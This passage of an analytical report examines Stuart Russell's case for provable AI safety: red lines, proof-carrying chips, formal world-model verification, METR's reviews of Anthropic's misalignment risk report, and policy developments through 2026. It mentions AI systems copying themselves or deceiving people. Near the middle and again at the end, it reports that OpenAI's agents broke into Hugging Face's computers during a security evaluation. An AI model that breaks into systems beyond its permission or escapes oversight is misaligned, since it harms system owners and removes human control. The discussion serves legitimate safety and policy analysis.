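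The experiment also measured helpfulness, not safety. The off-switch theorem applies to a machine that plays the game perfectly. The Minecraft assistant is a trained neural network that plays it fairly well, and nobody has proved what it will do. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing the user and another judging the result. That might make chatbots ask more questions and deceive people less, but the method would rely on the kind of black box that Russell wants to replace.

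### Red lines

Russell doesn't expect developers to prove that a system is safe in every way. In the July 2024 talk, he said that "safe" was too general to define because it depends on context and culture. But some behaviour is obviously unsafe, and regulators could ban it with red lines. His examples were AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons. The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines took up this idea.

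He thinks developers should have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross these lines, since they chose the technology and want to sell it. Makers of medicines and aeroplanes already have to provide similar proof. As a backup, he suggested a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch for any system that crosses a line. He wants the lines to be clear enough for a computer to detect violations. They should also be easy to defend in public, because he expects companies to spend billions fighting them.

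Some of his examples are much easier to define than others. Copying is an operation on files, so a rule could specify it fairly precisely. Whether breaking into a computer counts as a violation depends on permission, since security testers do it with the owner's consent. Advice on biological weapons is the hardest to define, because the same paragraph might help either a terrorist or someone developing a vaccine.

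Red lines wouldn't stop people who ignore the law, so Russell also wants to change the hardware. Computers today run almost anything they receive. With proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, a developer attaches a mathematical proof to a program, and the computer runs the program only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so chips could do it without consulting any authority. Russell would also prevent approved software from running on chips that don't check proofs, which would give people a reason to switch to chips that do.

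This is a clever way to enforce a rule, but someone has to express the rule mathematically first. A chip could check a proof that a program never touches a certain part of the computer's memory, but it can't check that the program never helps a terrorist until someone defines what that means as a property of the code.

### A proof about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues write that a safety guarantee would require a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that others could check. The world model should also be cautious, allowing for more outcomes than could really happen.

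The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that certain software bugs wouldn't make the landing fail, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Self-driving cars also lack proofs that they won't crash, although companies have spent heavily on making them safe.

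Biology is even harder. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to people is therefore far beyond current science. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that a world model only shifts the problem, because developers still have to convince people that the model matches reality. He adds that even a small language model is much too large for verification tools to analyse.

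The point about size has a partial answer. Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee for the whole system, including the hardware and software around the AI, so a simple checker could in principle block dangerous actions by a network that nobody understands. A reader who replied to Dickson pointed out that some proposals are much narrower than he implies. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser won't make certain known pathogens may be feasible even if proving that it will never make anything harmful is hopeless.

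AI has become much better at finding proofs since this dispute began, which makes verification easier. This progress doesn't help much with the world model, because a valid proof can start from a false description of the world.

Jaime Fernández Fisac, who works on robot safety at Princeton, made a related argument at the Paris conference. According to Lusinchi, he said that today's guardrails miss three things. First, whether an output is safe depends on what happens later, through processes already in motion. Second, it depends on how people respond and how the system responds to them. For example, each message from a chatbot might be harmless even though months of them leave someone dependent on it. Third, statistical assurances become unreliable when a failure would be catastrophic.

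This supports Russell's view that checking outputs isn't enough, but it also makes his standard harder to meet. A world model would have to predict how people behave over months or years, which is much harder than predicting the path of a spacecraft. A guarantee that a generally intelligent machine will never harm people's interests doesn't look achievable, at least with current methods, though guarantees for a few narrow behaviours do.

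### What companies can show in 2026

The closest AI companies come to Russell's standard is a written argument that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on judgements of likelihood. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models are severely and pervasively misaligned without its knowledge. If they are, it thinks catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

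Even if we generously take "very unlikely" to mean one in a thousand and assume that mitigation works nine times out of ten, the remaining risk is one in 10,000, which is 10,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. The comparison is rough, since his limit is for extinction and Anthropic's claims also cover lesser catastrophes, but better wording wouldn't close a gap that large.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and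 relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

This is strong evidence for Russell's complaint. If a system is safe because it is weak, it may stop being safe when the company improves it. But the review doesn't show that his alternative would work, since no one has built a system comparable to Anthropic's and proved it safe.

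In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, crossing a red line that Russell had named two years earlier. The incident shows that his example was realistic. It also shows that a rule against break-ins would need to specify which computers agents are allowed to attack, because agents in a security test may be supposed to break into something.

### Stopping until someone has a proof

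If no developer can provide the guarantee, requiring one amounts to a ban until somebody can. Russell accepts this. He told Bello in 2024 that companies should stop until they know how to control what they are building. He compared them to someone who plans to build a nuclear power station by making a big pile of enriched uranium and has no idea how to keep it from exploding.

The Guardian reported that Russell and Max Tegmark favoured a moratorium on AGI and tiered approval for AI at the Paris conference. Tiers make Russell's standard more practical, because a regulator can ask for much less evidence about a spam filter than about a system that might escape human control. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want developers to bear the burden of proof only above certain levels of risk or capability.

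The boundary of a moratorium would be hard to police. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a user can turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action, sending the answer to a robot and repeating the process. Regulators would also have to know which tier a system belonged in, and experts already disagree about this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after the nonprofit had received much more access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

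## What did the closing call to action ask for, and what has happened since?

The association issued its ten-point call to action on 7 February 2025, the second and last day of the conference. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the association drew the points from the conference's research and discussions and addressed them to lawmakers, academics and the public. The Center for AI Policy lists the audience as policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, so it is unclear whether the association was appealing to AI companies directly or asking lawmakers to deal with them.

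Accounts of the conference describe only five of the ten points:

- recognising how significant new developments in AI are
- preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society
- cooperating internationally
- setting binding safety standards
- spending more public money on research

These accounts don't give the exact wording, and they omit the other five points. They also don't specify which audience each point is for, though this is mostly clear from the content. Only lawmakers can pass binding standards or vote public money for research, which academics would then carry out. Anyone can recognise that AI is important, but it matters most that governments do, because they are unlikely to act on the other points otherwise.

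The points cover both safety and ethics, as the association's name does. Russell had been asking for binding standards all along, and speakers such as Maria Ressa worried mainly about disruption of institutions.

Russell's statement alongside the call, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes, was more emotional than the list. He said highly capable AI would probably be the biggest event in human history and called for decisive action so that it would not be the last. He said the conference and "the cooperative spirit of the AI Summit series" gave him hope, but that people had to turn hope into action soon. His praise for the summits was generous, since he had complained seven months earlier that someone was removing safety from their agenda.

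### Four days later

On 11 February the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the AI Action Summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. According to Danaylov, Vance said that American companies would set the global standard and that too much regulation would kill the industry just as it was taking off. Vance also said that AI should be free from "ideological bias" and would never replace workers, and he warned other governments against "tightening the screws" on American companies.

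Fifty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration. Knott found nothing concrete in it about risk or safety, and no mention of the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. That is slightly harsh, because in the French text, hosted by the Gendarmerie nationale, the signatories credit the earlier summits with strengthening cooperation on safety and take note of the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep working on transparency and on threats to the integrity of information. The last promise overlaps with the association's point about institutions, but it doesn't bind anyone to specific action.

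The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign, for different reasons. Vance thought governments were too keen on regulation. The British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little about national security. Its stated objection was closer to that of Max Tegmark, who said the declaration ignored what governments had agreed at Bletchley Park about AI smarter than people.

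On 14 February the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a retreat mainly from the ethical half of the association's agenda, since biological weapons and hacking are among Russell's red lines. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

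Lawfare gives four reasons why democracies changed course: the Trump administration's influence, competition between states, pressure from industry, and AI's growing record of success. The last doesn't address Russell's worry about what happens when AI works extremely well, though people understandably worry less about a technology that works.

There is little sign that the summit's leaders took notice of the call. Lusinchi wrote that lobbyists and governments pursuing their national interests were drowning out the people who wanted guardrails. According to Knott, speakers at a workshop for the national AI safety institutes called the summit "a wasted opportunity", partly because AI companies weren't required to present their safety procedures for others to criticise.

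The research presented around the summit was better received. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn said that safety discussions at the side events had dealt seriously with present-day harms, not just hypothetical ones.

The Center for AI Policy supported stronger rules but saw a problem with the conference's audience, most of whom were already convinced. It wanted advocates to engage with people who opposed regulation because they worried about economic competition or national security, or distrusted government. A list of requests does this poorly because it states what the association wants without answering opponents' objections.

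### The case against strict rules

Those objections are stronger than Vance made them sound. If AI can bring the benefits Russell himself expects, including cheap healthcare for everyone, people will die because of delays. Regulators would also be guessing. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who wants new legal institutions for AI, admitted at the conference that nobody yet knows what limits and standards to impose. Lawmakers who acted now might require the wrong tests for years. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones, so the rules might also protect the companies that most need watching.

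Hadfield drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. She said governments should start building the capacity to respond now, so that they can act quickly once they know more. This is a good answer to the objection about ignorance, but it supports inspectors and legal powers more than detailed standards. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, speaking in a BBC broadcast from the summit, questioned whether regulation and innovation conflict at all. She cited pharmaceuticals, a heavily regulated industry that still innovates.

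Competition between states is harder to answer. Suppose that a careful country is racing a careless one to build AGI. Let $q$ be the chance that the careful country wins, $a$ the chance of disaster if it does, and $b$ the chance of disaster if its rival wins. The overall risk is

$$qa + (1-q)b.$$

A strict law makes $a$ smaller, but it may also slow the careful country down and make $q$ smaller. The table uses invented numbers to show what can happen.

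| Situation | $q$ | $a$ | $b$ | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strict rules | 80% | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| Strict rules in the careful country only | 50% | 3% | 15% | 9% |
| Strict rules in both countries | 80% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| No strict rules, and neither country can control AGI | 80% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| The same, with strict rules in one country | 50% | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |

In the second row, the law makes the careful country's AI safer but the world more dangerous. So someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and still oppose strict national rules.

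This argument works only if the rival is much more dangerous. Tegmark, who thinks nobody knows how to control AGI, told the conference that a US-China race to build it would be a "suicide race". If he is right, it hardly matters who wins, and rules in even one country help, as the last two rows show. The rival may also be less careless than people assume. Knott reports that the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who spoke at a Chinese AI safety event in Paris that week, was serious about studying and reducing the hazards.

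Risk in the table is lowest when both countries have rules, so the requests for binding standards and international cooperation make much more sense together than separately. But each country would need a way to check that the other wasn't cheating.

### Red lines at the United Nations

In September 2025 a group of campaigners asked governments for an agreement of this kind. Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level United Nations meeting, according to the press release by CeSIA (2025), a French AI safety nonprofit. The signatories wanted governments to agree on clear red lines by the end of 2026, with compliance that others could verify. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists dangers including engineered pandemics, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so it too combines safety with ethics.

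Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson signed the open letter, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. Armangau (2025) reported in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* that European lawmakers also backed it.

At a press briefing, Russell said companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". He added that everyone else "must know that they are doing it", The Verge Today reports. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, another nonprofit behind the call, said companies' own safety policies fell short on enforcement. She thought an independent global institution should eventually define, monitor and enforce the red lines.

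There is no good reason to credit the conference with the campaign, because Russell had proposed red lines in July 2024, before the association was incorporated. In the press release, he repeated almost word for word his Paris line about AI not being the last event in human history, and Ressa and Hinton had also spoken in Paris, but this overlap shows only that the same people were still making the same case.

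Semafor doubted that the United States and China would slow down enough to adopt red lines, and so far it has been right. The UN has made progress, but slowly. According to a United Nations briefing, its scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, produced a preliminary report before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN scheduled for 6–7 July 2026 in Geneva. The conference didn't cause this either, since UN members had committed to both the panel and the dialogue in September 2024.

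The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking for red lines in 2026. In a speech published by the United Nations, he said that machines could inform high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, but that people had to make them. His red lines would limit what people use AI for, whereas Russell's would limit what an AI system can do, whatever its users want.

Guterres came closer to Russell's approach when he proposed a pledge on child safety. It would require companies to prove that a system was safe before children could use it, though through testing and independent oversight rather than mathematics.

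There is no sign of a binding international agreement, with less than four weeks left before the campaign's deadline. Governments have partly met the request for cooperation, since they now have a scientific panel and a forum for discussion.

Some of the pressure for more action now comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to regulate the pace of AI development. According to Asia Business Daily's *Over 1,100 AI Professionals Call for Regulating AI Development Pace*, they argued that automated AI research was moving beyond what people could understand and control, and that they needed time to set up security measures and oversight. The signatories probably understand the technology, and many of them would profit from building it faster. Their letter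 fits Russell's claim that AI companies would like to slow down but can't do it alone.

### Binding laws and voluntary promises

The European Union already has binding rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU passed the act in 2024, so it was not a result of the conference.

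In the United States, individual states have gone furthest with binding rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe three laws for developers of the most advanced systems.

| State | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
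| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The state laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure. A developer has to publish its plans for managing risk and report what goes wrong, but it can release a system without showing that the risk is acceptably small. The penalties are also light. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

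The Illinois audits are the closest of the three states' requirements to what Russell wants, because he insists that outsiders must be able to check a company's claims. But auditors need a standard to check a company against, and no existing standard would satisfy Russell.

There is no evidence that legislators in any of these states were following the association's call. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed months before the conference.

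At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

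This is a remarkable change for an administration whose vice-president had gone to Paris to talk about opportunity, but it might have little effect. The Center for AI Policy wrote after the conference that voluntary commitments had already proved insufficient, and Google's decision to drop its promise about weapons shows how easily a company can abandon one. The request for binding standards has been partly met. The EU and three American states have passed binding rules, but none requires developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it.

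### Recognition, disruption and money

The association has largely got the recognition it asked for, which was the easiest of its requests to grant. Few governments now treat advanced AI as a minor matter, and the White House went from dismissing talk of safety to negotiating an accord on it in about a year and a half.

Governments have done much less to prevent disruption. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned in July 2026 that the world had to prepare immediately for a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. Their warning suggests that they did not think governments were ready. Russell had signed a similar declaration in March as the association's president. It was published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, and described the gap in AI governance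 as becoming a crisis. The signatories' request has not been met. They included Ressa, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, so the alliance between safety and ethics has lasted beyond the conference.

The request for public research money is the hardest to judge, because accounts of the call give neither an amount nor a field of research. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, partly financed by companies and charities. The fund is useful for a small field, but tiny compared with the global institute that Russell had wanted a year earlier. Judging by this fund, governments have met only a small part of the request.

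### Back in Paris

The association held its second conference, IASEAI '26, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in February 2026. More than 800 researchers attended, compared with about 650 people the year before. Forbes called it the most important AI governance meeting of the year but said most business leaders had never heard of it. If Forbes was right about business leaders, the association had grown without solving the problem the Center for AI Policy noticed at the first conference.

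Russell came to it from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit. According to Courthouse News, he had told an interviewer there that AI systems might take control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage". At a side event on 20 February, he argued that countries have to coordinate because the harms cross borders, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

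Russell's basic argument had not changed. He still quoted Turing's prediction that machines would take control, and said nobody had yet answered it, but he now talked much more about what AI systems were already doing. In the 2025 remarks that Forrester reports, he described humanity as only about to board the aeroplane. A year later, according to NDTV, he said humanity seemed to be losing control and pointed to signs from the previous week or two. The "flashing warning signals" he described at UNESCO a few days later were also things that had already happened.

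Pointing to a warning signal makes his case easier to check, but the signal could be a false alarm. The aeroplane comparison avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on how any existing system behaves. Five months after he spoke, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the warning look considerably better founded.
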